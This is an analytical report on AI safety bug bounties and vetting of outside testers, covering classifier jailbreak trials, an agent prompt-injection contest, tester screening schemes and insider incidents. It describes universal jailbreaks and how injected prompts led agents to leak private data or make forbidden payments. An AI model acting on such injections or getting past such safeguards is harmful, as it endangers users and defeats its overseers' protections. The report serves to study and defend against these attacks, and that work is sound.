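The most detailed results for safeguards come from Anthropic, which has run several rounds of bounties on one set of filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. The filters are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden.

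In the first large trial, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, through HackerOne. They offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get the guarded model to answer ten harmful questions. A method counted as universal if, on all ten questions, it produced answers with at least half as much relevant detail as those from a model without safeguards.

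Nobody managed it, though Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants did extract some harmful information, but none got more than six of the ten answers in about as much detail as the unguarded model gave.

Sharma and colleagues traced one apparently successful attack to a programming error in the surrounding software, which let participants receive a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. The bounty was meant to test a model's safeguards, but this report exposed an infrastructure flaw that partly undid one, which is a good argument for testing the two together.

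The main weakness of this trial is that the prototype was too strict for a product, refusing far more harmless requests than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues later built a more practical version, which raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, but they tested it with automated attacks. It refused more than 95% of them, while the model alone refused 14%. Automated attacks are useful for comparing versions, but they do not adapt to a defense as a person does.

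Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded version of Claude for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total. Invited testers had spent a similar number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the comparison is a little unfair to them because they had faced the unusually strict prototype.

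Anthropic kept running the private bounty as it rebuilt the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four systems. Participants now faced eight questions. A flaw counted as "high-risk" if it drew answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's on more than five questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it did so on all eight.

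| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 |

The final version refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests, so this time the participants were attacking a system that a company could sell. In 1,736 hours of testing, they found only one high-risk flaw, which took its finder 30 hours.

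The downward trend in the table is encouraging but uncertain, because the counts are so small. At the earliest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, but would produce at most one about 12% of the time by chance. At the two-stage version's rate, they would produce at most one about 48% of the time, so there is little evidence that the last two systems differ. These calculations treat each attempt as independent, but one person may send hundreds of variations on the same idea, which makes the evidence weaker. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payment scheme between rounds.

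A jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards can also make the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions under two kinds of attack. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. The large gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a jailbreak that barely reduces the model's capability.

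### Contests open to all comers

Contests put many people on the same target for a short time, which makes it easier to measure the effort. In spring 2025, Gray Swan, a company that organizes attacks on AI models, worked with the UK AI Security Institute to run a large contest in attacking AI agents (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*). Participants tried 1.8 million prompt injections on 22 agents in 44 simulated settings, and more than 60,000 made an agent break its rules, for instance by giving out private data or making a forbidden payment.

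The attacks had a success rate of about 3%, but attackers can keep trying. When the researchers later replayed the best attacks, nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much safer. The agents are now more than a year old, so these 2025 results may not apply to current models. The settings were also simulated, and a real company would have had other defenses around the agent.

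*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where visitors were asked to find flaws in OLMo, an openly published language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The organizers learned more about judging reports than about the model.

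A flaw here meant behavior that contradicted the model's documentation, which the organizers had deliberately filled with overstated claims. Participants had to give evidence of a problem and show that it was important and violated one of the claims. Most were used to proving that an exploit could work once, but the judges wanted proof that the problem occurred regularly. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, often because they only gave another example of a known failure.

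To keep people interested on the first day, the judges offered $50 for a good single example and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants quickly found they could produce single jailbreaks in bulk, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer found the change frustrating but learned to build larger cases and earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think the engineer would have given up without the early $50 awards.

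While reading reports, the judges also discovered a mistake of their own. They had set up OLMo's safety filter so that when it caught a harmful request, the system only prompted the model again to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This made the system easier to jailbreak than they had expected, and none of the participants knew why. As in Anthropic's first trial, some of the apparent weakness in a safeguard came from the software around it.

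### Should bounties pay for jailbreaks?

The most common complaint about these programs is that the public ones exclude jailbreaks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls their scope too narrow. It argues that companies should at least pay for jailbreaks that give real help with weapons or cyberattacks, and should accept public submissions as far as possible.

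Google responds that a bounty is the wrong tool for problems with a model's content. A bounty is meant to bring in security flaws quickly and reward the finder promptly. Google prefers to collect bad answers through reporting buttons inside its products, which also record the model and the context. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also excluded harmful answers that anyone could already find online. OpenAI used to make a similar argument against using bounties for content problems, writing in its 2023 bounty rules that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed."

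This reply has some support from DEF CON, where judges received more single jailbreaks than they could use once they offered even small payments for them. A company with hundreds of millions of users would receive far more, and each report probably wouldn't lead to a specific fix.

The argument is much weaker for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic showed that a company can pay for them without being overwhelmed by reports if it fixes the questions in advance, grades the answers against a standard and sets a high threshold. Its engineers also used the results to identify two classes of attack on the older classifiers, and they redesigned the system to resist them. OpenAI has since changed its practice and now pays for universal jailbreaks in biology, though it keeps them out of its public safety bounty.

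Neither company has a standing bounty for a universal jailbreak that unlocks help with cyberattacks, though one for biology can earn $35,000 or $50,000. Anthropic's first program for universal jailbreaks, in August 2024, did include cybersecurity, according to the essay. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in Claude today can email Anthropic, and one of the company's occasional special rounds may cover the subject.

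### How reliable must an attack be?

OpenAI will pay for a prompt injection that hijacks an agent only if it works at least half the time. One essay calls this far too strict, because a rare failure can still do great damage. Even an attack that works one time in ten would hijack about 100 agents if 1,000 read it. Against a single target, ten independent tries would succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

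OpenAI's rule is narrower than the essay suggests. In the announcement, it applies only to third-party prompt injection and data theft. The essay also quotes rules under which OpenAI will consider less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

Reliable attacks are easier to confirm and to test fixes against. If an attack works half the time, an engineer who runs it five times will almost certainly see it succeed, and can check a fix with another five runs. If it works one time in a hundred, the engineer needs about 300 runs for similar confidence, and another 300 after each attempted fix. That would be a serious burden for a person typing by hand but a small one for an AI company that can automate the test, so OpenAI could probably set a lower threshold and pay a lower reward for attacks that only meet that one.

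### Six awards at $250

The essay also found that OpenAI's safety bounty had paid for only six flaws, and that the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum reward. Its author suggests that OpenAI's products may already be robust, that too few people may know about the program, or that the company may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. The author thinks the first explanation is the most likely but notes that outsiders can't check it, because OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejected or why.

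OpenAI announced the program's launch on March 25, 2026, not in July 2025 as the essay says. The essay appeared before OpenAI raised its biology reward on July 9, so the six awards probably took between one and four months, which makes the record look less meager. Quinn reported that OpenAI made two of them within days of the launch. In bounties for ordinary software, it is common for awards to come quickly at first and then slow down.

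Even so, the low average suggests that the program is finding few serious problems. The products may be robust, or the $7,500 maximum may give skilled people little reason to spend weeks on an agent when they could look for a $30,000 flaw in the same company's software. OpenAI may also have moved some of the better reports to its security bounty, since the teams that run the two programs pass reports back and forth. The number of awards is not enough to tell which of these explanations are right. Knowing how many people tried and how many hours they spent would help a good deal.

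The complaint about short testing windows is now largely out of date. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a round that lasted about a week, according to one recollection. OpenAI's earlier biology bounty ran for about three months. One of Anthropic's testers needed 100 hours to find a flaw, which would hardly have been possible in a week alongside a job.

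Anthropic and OpenAI now accept reports all year. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes an ongoing program that gives accepted participants free access to a model with the latest safeguards. OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent in July and doubled the reward to $50,000. Both companies still choose among applicants and require them to sign NDAs, which limits the number of testers and how much outsiders can learn from their findings.

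### Why a quiet bounty is weak evidence

How strongly a lack of serious reports suggests that a system has no serious flaws depends on how hard people looked, and for most bounties nobody knows. Anthropic is unusual in having published the hours spent and attempts made, so readers can work out how much its best result can show.

Participants in the first Constitutional Classifiers trial found no universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours. If discoveries occur at random at a steady rate, there would be a 5% chance of that result even if the rate were one per 1,570 hours. The trial therefore makes higher rates unlikely but doesn't rule out lower ones. Ten professionals working full time for three months, roughly what RAND expects of a criminal syndicate, would put in about 4,800 hours. At one discovery per 1,570 hours, they would find about three universal jailbreaks.

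That estimate assumes that attackers are no better than the bounty's participants, but some are better. Participants made 569,000 attempts against Anthropic's two-stage system and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty then found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. This may be the paper's most important result for anyone deciding how much to trust a bounty, because the same defense failed against people with different skills and equipment.

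The final version yielded one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic has good evidence that an ordinary skilled tester would struggle against this version for weeks. It has much less evidence about a well-equipped team, because the bounty missed what such a team could find in an earlier version.

The problem is worse for infrastructure because companies rarely publish how much testing took place. Thousands of people may sign up for a bounty and never look at the target. Others may have moved on to another program or sold the best vulnerabilities they found to a broker.

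### Why the weights are mostly off limits

Google and 0DIN will pay bounties for stolen model weights, but their testers generally start outside the company, with the same access as any customer. None of the programs in the table gives testers initial access to the network where a company trains its models or stores the weights. To reach the weights, a tester must first break through the public products, and the rules make it hard to go much further.

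Anthropic's rules allow a tester to exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove that it exists, and prohibit downloading or keeping any data. Someone who got into one server could report it but could not use it to look for a path to the next, as a real thief would need to do. The rules also exclude phishing, insiders and physical intrusion, so they rule out many of the routes that RAND lists for reaching model weights.

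The restrictions are sensible for a program that anyone can join. An ordinary flaw stops being dangerous once the company repairs it, but a copy of the weights stays useful to whoever holds it, and the company cannot make an anonymous researcher in another country delete it. Permitting attacks on the most sensitive systems would also make real intruders harder to detect, because the security team would have to decide whether each alarm came from an authorized tester or an intruder. A careless test could interrupt a training run that costs millions of dollars.

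Higher rewards would not remove these problems. If Google offered $5 million for a stolen copy of its weights, more people would try to steal one, and the company would know little about most of them. In 2025, OpenAI instead hired SpecterOps, a firm that specializes in simulated attacks, to test its corporate, cloud and production systems continuously.

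## How are outside testers vetted, and what does vetting prove?

A company that wants outsiders to examine its most sensitive systems needs to know more about them than a public bug bounty requires. It can use vetted testers, who have passed checks on their identity, skill, record or background. The same checks can be used for people who look for flaws in infrastructure and people who attack a model's safeguards, but most experience with these checks comes from infrastructure testing.

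Companies can check a tester's identity and skill fairly easily. Judging whether the tester will misuse access is much harder, because that depends on what they do later. Several popular checks measure skill but provide almost no evidence of honesty.

### Identity

HackerOne verifies the identity of everyone who submits a report to a paid bounty. The researcher photographs an official document and then their own face, and a contractor compares the images. HackerOne does not ask for this in unpaid disclosure programs, so people can still report flaws anonymously but can't collect a reward.

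An identity check is quick and makes it harder for a banned tester to return under a new name. It cannot show who does the testing afterwards, since a verified researcher may lend their account to someone else. Criminals can also use stolen documents, and a state can issue its agents real passports in false names. Knowing a tester's name is probably most useful after something has gone wrong, when the company may want to sue or call the police.

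Identity checks deter researchers who work under pseudonyms, some of whom fear their employer or their government. A platform can help by holding the names itself. When the Pentagon ran its first bounty in 2016, some worried that hackers would see it as an attempt to build a database of them. Using HackerOne as an intermediary eased that concern, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*.

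A company can still download the full names and countries of background-checked researchers if it asks them to sign its own agreement through HackerOne. The records can also leak. A researcher using the name frozensolid (2021) reported in *Mishandling of hackerone clear background checks* that HackerOne's vetting process had disclosed another hacker's information.

### Past work and tests of skill

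A platform's best evidence about a researcher is usually their past reports. To apply for HackerOne's background-checked group, a researcher must have earned at least $15,000 in bounties and met minimum scores for past reports. At OpenAI's average award this spring, earning that much would take about 25 awards.

A long record of bug reports shows that a tester can find real flaws and has followed the rules, at least while the stakes were small. An ordinary fraudster would struggle to fake such a record, but a state could do it cheaply by giving a recruit minor flaws to report, and the bounties would repay part of the cost. Requiring a long record also excludes newcomers, including machine-learning experts who have never hunted ordinary bugs. A company that already knows such a person can invite them by name, and they can then complete the remaining checks.

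Newcomers can also qualify by passing a skill test. Synack, an American company that supplies vetted testers, sets applicants a private hacking contest but accepts certain professional certificates instead. Certificates can take years to earn. CREST, a nonprofit that accredits security firms, suggests about 6,000 hours of experience for its mid-level exams and 10,000 for its top-level exams.

Candidates can cheat by having someone else take an online test or by getting hold of the questions. In August 2020, files from the British security firm NCC Group appeared online, and an investigator found that 25 of about 400 contained material related to CREST's exams. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that people at the firm had broken the exam rules on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. No candidate appeared to have gained an advantage.

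Even a cheat-proof skill exam would not show what a tester intends to do. Synack concedes that assessing skill shows only whether someone can do a given task. The most skilled testers could also do the most damage, so checks on honesty matter more when the skill test is demanding.

### References and employers

Someone who has worked with a tester for years may know things that no document records. Synack lets existing members refer newcomers, but most referrals only move an application up the queue for résumé review. A referral from one of the 20 or so members whom Synack honors each year lets the newcomer skip that review.

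References require little except time, but friends can write them for each other, and an honest referee may have misjudged the tester. References also favor people who already have contacts in the field.

When an employer vouches for its staff, the client does not have to check each tester. Anthropic relies on this in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which gives approved security teams models that refuse fewer requests. For offensive work, the organization must attest that it runs background checks and takes other precautions.

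A front company could attest to anything, so Anthropic asks for evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Freelancers are at a disadvantage because they have no employer to vouch for them.

### Criminal records, debts and divided loyalties

A criminal check finds only convictions in the records the checker can search, so someone the police have never caught will pass. For researchers in the United States, HackerOne's contractor checks state and federal criminal records, a sex-offender registry and the Treasury's sanctions watchlist. In other countries it checks as much as local law allows, so what a clean result shows varies by country.

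These checks exclude people with old convictions who may now be honest. They also exclude all researchers from 14 places, including Israel, which has a large security industry, from HackerOne's background-checked programs, because HackerOne says such checks are illegal there.

A financial check looks for debts that might make a person easier to bribe. It will miss hidden money, and it penalizes people who fell into debt through illness or bad luck.

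Conflict-of-interest declarations are meant to reveal competing loyalties. Synack turns away employees and contractors of rival bounty companies. It says applicants to its pool for American public-sector work must also declare any second citizenship. Declarations cost almost nothing and are useful because honest people often fail to notice their own conflicts, and a proven lie gives the company a simple reason to remove someone. They don't screen out people who mean harm, who will lie. Strict rules would be awkward for AI companies, since many people who understand advanced models have worked for a competitor or hope to.

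### Government clearance

Government clearance also covers records that private companies can't see. In the UK, a common level called Security Check includes a search of criminal and credit records and a check by MI5. According to CREST, it usually takes at least six weeks, and applicants normally need to have lived in the UK for five years. The residency requirement excludes most foreign nationals, regardless of skill.

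A tester may claim a clearance that has lapsed or never existed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, tells customers to confirm clearances themselves. A real clearance is strong evidence that the authorities found nothing alarming, but weaker evidence that the tester is not a foreign agent whose employers have spent years keeping the agent's record clean.

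### Accreditation of firms

A company that hires a testing firm can rely on an outside body, such as CREST, to assess the firm. CREST examines a firm's policies, contracts, insurance and methods, and expects it to screen staff to a British standard, BS 7858. Under CREST's *Annual membership options and fee structures*, a firm with revenue under £1 million would pay at least £10,500 in its first year to be accredited for penetration testing. That sum is trivial for a large consultancy but an obstacle for two specialists who have just started a firm. CREST halves the fee for small firms in lower-income countries.

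Accreditation covers the firm, and buyers may assume too much about the individual testers. CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* does not require each tester to hold a CREST qualification, although CREST assesses whether the team has suitable skills. A firm could also use its best testers to win the contract and then assign junior staff to the work.

In August 2026 CREST introduced an accreditation for firms that test AI systems. Assessors look at how a firm tests the model and the data, tools and software around it. Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that firms must already hold the ordinary penetration-testing accreditation or apply for the two together. That rule gives buyers a known baseline, but it adds cost for AI specialists who have never tested ordinary networks.

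CHECK, the NCSC's own scheme for testing government systems and critical infrastructure, is stricter about individuals. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every tester to have at least Security Check clearance and a professional title in security testing, and bars testers from doing CHECK work for another member firm. According to The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider*, a firm that wants to join must supply two recent test reports and can apply only when the NCSC opens applications.

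After a firm joins CHECK, the NCSC samples its reports at random through the year. That makes the scheme harder to cheat than one that reviews only applications. But the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) warns customers that membership doesn't guarantee that using a firm is free of security risk. The NCSC also hasn't assessed whether member firms can handle specialized technology, such as industrial control systems, so an AI company would need to ask whether a firm can handle its training clusters.

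### Hack the Pentagon

Hack the Pentagon, the US government's first bug bounty, was the best-known early experiment with a crowd of screened outside testers. It ran from April 18 to May 12, 2016, and covered ordinary security flaws in five public websites. HackerOne managed the program and hired a private firm to run background checks.

Reports from the time differ about when the checks took place. Hackett (2016) wrote that the Pentagon would screen people who submitted a valid report, and that they could refuse the criminal check if they gave up the reward. But Lemos (2016), in *Pentagon Bug Bounty Program Attracts Strong Hacker Interest*, reported at the program's halfway point that more than 500 people had gone through background checks and begun to take part. If the checks came only before payment, a criminal could have tested the websites and gone unpaid.

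The Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016) lists 1,410 participants. About 250 of them submitted reports, so more than four in five submitted nothing. Of the 1,189 reports, only 138, or about 12%, described valid flaws that nobody else had reported first.

The flaws had escaped the Pentagon's earlier penetration tests. The whole program cost $150,000, or roughly $1,090 for each valid flaw, and about half of the total went to the hackers. The Pentagon estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit, but nobody ran that audit to see what it would have found.

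These results are good evidence for bounties but weak evidence for vetting, because there was no unscreened group to compare with. The websites were also already open to attack by anyone on the internet. Jobert Abma of HackerOne told Canadian legislators, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that this is true of most systems in a bounty. For those systems, a background check excludes people from the test who could attack anyway. This argument fails for an internal network that holds model weights, because the test itself gives outsiders new access.

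### The Synack Red Team

Synack runs a permanent private crowd, again mainly for infrastructure. An applicant goes through these steps:

1. Synack reviews the applicant's résumé.
2. The applicant joins a waiting list, from which Synack picks people whose skills and region match what customers need.
3. The applicant takes the hands-on skill test.
4. An interviewer judges how well the applicant fits the team and takes the required declarations.
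5. Synack checks the applicant's background and identity.
6. The new member trains on the platform and its rules.

Some certificates let an applicant skip Synack's résumé review, waiting list and skill test, but Synack lists none that replaces the interview or the background check.

Synack reports in *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers* that it has more than 1,500 researchers and has historically accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. That rate mostly reflects applicants' skill and how much work Synack has for them, so it is weak evidence that the people accepted are trustworthy. Synack does not publish how many applicants fail the background check.

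Synack excludes residents of countries under American sanctions or trade restrictions, and names China and Russia as examples. Its public-sector pool takes only citizens of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. These rules are easy to enforce and probably remove some risk, since a government can pressure people who live within its reach. They also exclude many honest people for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

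Synack says its members have found thousands of vulnerabilities for clients including the US Army, the Air Force and the tax service. It also monitors members' conduct and removes people when necessary. Without figures on removals or misconduct, outsiders can't tell whether the admission steps made the group safer or whether any improvement came mostly from the monitoring.

### How AI companies now grade trust

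OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to vet people on a large scale for a different purpose, which is to decide who may use their models for security work that the models would normally refuse to help with. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI explained that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a developer who wants to fix them or from someone planning an attack. Knowing who is asking helps the company judge which is more likely.

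OpenAI launched that program in February 2026. According to the technology news site The Stack, the company later added two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for offensive testing. Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers in October.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, sorting vulnerabilities, checking patches | Individuals aged 18 or over, and organizations | Identity check and a physical security key for individuals; business verification for organizations |
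| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, developing and testing exploits | Organizations | Separate approval with stronger verification |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business verification, a description of the work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Proof of professional testing work; the organization attests to background checks |
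| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users each | In-depth review together with the US government |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, although heavy demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It has no target for Specialized Access. OpenAI sends organizations through a verification company, Persona, and then runs its own eligibility and suitability checks (*Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*). An organization approved for Daybreak Red still needs separate permission to use GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialized for security work.

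Some of the evidence would be easy for a dishonest applicant to obtain. A testing firm can meet Anthropic's evidence requirement for Red Team Access with a CREST or CHECK accreditation, or with one recent credit for finding a publicly cataloged vulnerability. A capable criminal group could register a business and earn such a credit. But Anthropic says that meeting the requirement does not guarantee approval, and it may look at much more than it lists.

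### Would the same checks do for testing the company itself?

A company could reasonably use trusted-access approval as a first filter for its own testers, because it would already know who they were and have some proof that they did professional security work. But the approval was never meant to show that a person could be trusted with the company's secrets.

Conflicts of interest matter much more for internal testing, because a dishonest internal tester can harm the AI company, while someone who abuses a permissive model will usually attack a third party. A rival developer's security team might be a respectable user of Daybreak Red, but OpenAI would be foolish to show that team its training code.

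The approvals also go mainly to organizations. Anthropic accepts the employer's statement about background checks and lets the employer choose the users from its testing team. At 75 users each, 100 approved organizations could bring in 7,500 people whom Anthropic had never assessed individually. That may be tolerable for a service that Anthropic can monitor and switch off, but it would be reckless for access to a training method, which a tester can remember after losing access.

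OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This is a sensible way to ration a powerful tool, but it doesn't test whether the applicant is honest. Anthropic's program relaxes only its safeguards on cyber work, so approval isn't evidence that someone should handle dangerous biological answers in a jailbreak bounty.

The trusted-access programs also help determine who has the best tools for outside testing. The Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI used Anthropic's Claude. An independent bounty hunter who applies today can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but neither company takes individual applications for the tiers that allow exploit development. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this selective access as a new center of power in the security industry. There is no sign that either company has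 used selective access to hold back people who test its own systems, but both could do so.

### Why the size of the pool matters

Screening can remove most harmful applicants and still let some through. Suppose 1,000 people apply to test a company's systems, and ten of them mean harm. The company's screen rejects 80% of those ten, but it also wrongly rejects 10% of the 990 honest applicants. The company then admits 893 people, two of whom mean harm.

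If the company picks 200 of the 893 at random, the chance that the pool includes at least one of the two harmful people is about 40% (1 − 693/893 × 692/892). If it picks only 20, the chance is about 4%.

| Chance of admitting at least one harmful person | Pool of 200 | Pool of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 89% | 18% |
| Screen rejects 80% of harmful applicants | 40% | 4% |
| Screen rejects 20% of harmful applicants | 87% | 17% |

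Screening helps a lot in this example, but 20 unscreened testers would still be safer than 200 who had passed the better screen. A company should therefore decide how many testers a sensitive job needs before it spends more on background checks. The drawback of a small pool is that each tester can find only a limited number of flaws.

The bottom row may be closer to the truth for the attackers who matter most. A screen that stops most petty criminals could miss nearly every agent a state has prepared to pass it, and it would then be worth very little. A second check helps only if it catches people the first one misses. Someone with a convincing false identity will probably pass the criminal record check too, because that identity has no convictions.

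The better screen also turned away 99 honest people to stop eight harmful ones. In practice, a disproportionate number of those 99 would be foreigners, beginners and people without an employer, and research on bounties suggests that testers with unusual backgrounds find flaws that others miss.

### Does screening predict betrayal?

The public evidence does not show that vetting keeps out testers who would cause harm. HackerOne, Synack, CREST and the NCSC describe their checks in some detail, but those descriptions include no figures on how many approved testers later caused harm. CREST says that vetting alone cannot guarantee that a person will be reliable in the future. The 80% in the example above is invented because there is no good measured figure.

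A convincing study would be very hard to run. Betrayal is rare, and some of it is never discovered. People who fail a screen don't get access, so nobody learns whether they would have abused it. Suppose, again for illustration, that one unscreened tester in 1,000 does serious harm each year and that screening halves the rate. Researchers would have to follow about 47,000 screened testers and 47,000 unscreened ones for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be about 30 times the size of Synack's crowd, and no company would give sensitive access to the unscreened group.

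Any prediction based on vetting would also become less reliable with time. According to CREST, a Security Check clearance lasts five years for contractors and ten for permanent employees. HackerOne's *Clear Rules of Engagement* allows the company to repeat background checks while a researcher remains in the pool. A repeat check could reveal a new conviction, but it would probably miss a new grudge or a private offer from a foreign intelligence service.

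## How can the damage be limited if a trusted tester turns out to be untrustworthy?

Any screening process will approve some people it should have rejected, so a company has to decide in advance how much harm one of them could do. Few of the publicly known betrayals involve AI companies. Most concern infrastructure or confidential information, and few concern flaws in models' safeguards, but they still give a fair idea of which protections fail.

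### What people with access have done

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's environment, and said it had detected no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

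The details come from Bloomberg's unnamed source, although the group also showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* excerpts the source's account. One person had legitimate access through a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group guessed Mythos's online address from the format of other models' addresses, which had leaked in a data breach at Mercor, a training startup. It used Mythos to build simple websites and avoided cybersecurity requests so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

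The dates suggest that this is the same episode in which contractors used an access key to reach Mythos Preview while its biological filters were off. If so, the group had a more dangerous tool than its simple websites imply.

The leak of Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly happened through a contractor that tested models. *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (The Next Web, 2026) attributes it to the vendor's controls being weaker than Anthropic's own. This is a better explanation than the number of people with access. David Lindner, a security chief at another company, said in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access, but a shorter customer list would not have prevented access through the contractor.

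A HackerOne employee who triaged bug reports passed customers' reports off as new discoveries to collect more bounties. The Hacker News (2022) reported that the employee had access from April 4 to June 23, 2022. HackerOne began investigating only after a customer complained on June 22 about an intimidating message from someone describing a flaw much like one already reported through HackerOne. Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* (2022) reports that HackerOne identified the employee and cut off access in under 24 hours, and gave some of the credit to its earlier investment in logging. It notified seven customers.

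In 2025, American prosecutors charged two cybersecurity professionals over attacks with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Both worked for companies that help ransomware victims, one at the incident-response firm Sygnia and the other as a negotiator at DigitalMint, according to The Record's *Ransomware responders plead guilty to using ALPHV in attacks on US organizations*. A third man, also a negotiator, pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had sold five clients' confidential negotiating positions to their attackers to help them get the highest possible ransoms, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. The three men also carried out their own attacks on other victims and extorted about $1.2 million from one of them. The third man was sentenced to 70 months in prison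 and the others to 48 months each.

Uber's case is different because the people it paid had never been trusted testers. In 2016, intruders copied records on about 57 million users and demanded money. The Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* describes how Uber's security chief arranged to pay them $100,000 in bitcoin before the company knew their names. The intruders signed NDAs that falsely stated they had taken no data. The security chief justified the payment as a bug bounty, although Uber's bounties had a nominal cap of $10,000, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. The intruders later broke into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to ransom its data too.

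In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal inquiry and concealing a felony. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that he lost his appeal, and the docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) shows that he then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the case. The lesson for a company planning a test is that a signed promise lets it sue someone who has copied its data but does not get the data back.

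Employees pose the same problem as outsiders. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reports that an OpenAI engineer charged in October 2026 with bugging an executive meeting room has pleaded not guilty and faces trial in January.

### Giving each tester less to take

Least privilege means giving people only the permissions their task requires. A tester assigned to one model should get an error when trying to reach any other model, even if they know its address. If Bloomberg's source described the Mythos case correctly, a separate permission for each model could have stopped the group at its first attempt.

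Narrow permissions, though, can keep testers from finding flaws that attackers would use, since attackers aren't confined to an assignment. The Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI's code repository by combining two flaws. A tester who could see only one of them might have rated it as minor.

To test infrastructure, a company can also build a copy of its systems that contains nothing worth stealing. Engineers duplicate the servers, software and settings, then fill the storage with random numbers instead of model weights and invented user records instead of real ones. The file of random numbers should be as large as the real weights, because part of the test is whether anyone notices several terabytes being transferred.

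Testers who work only on a copy of the company's network will miss the old accounts, temporary exceptions and forgotten backups that build up on the real one, because nobody thinks to duplicate them. Thieves look for these weaknesses. A copy is also little use for testing a model's safeguards, because a stand-in model fails in different ways from the real one. For those tests, the company has to let people use the real model through an interface, without giving them access to the weights.

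A company can also limit each tester to one part of the system. Suppose there are four parts, and an attack needs two flaws, each equally likely to be in any part. Three times out of four, the flaws will be in different parts, so no single tester could see the whole attack.

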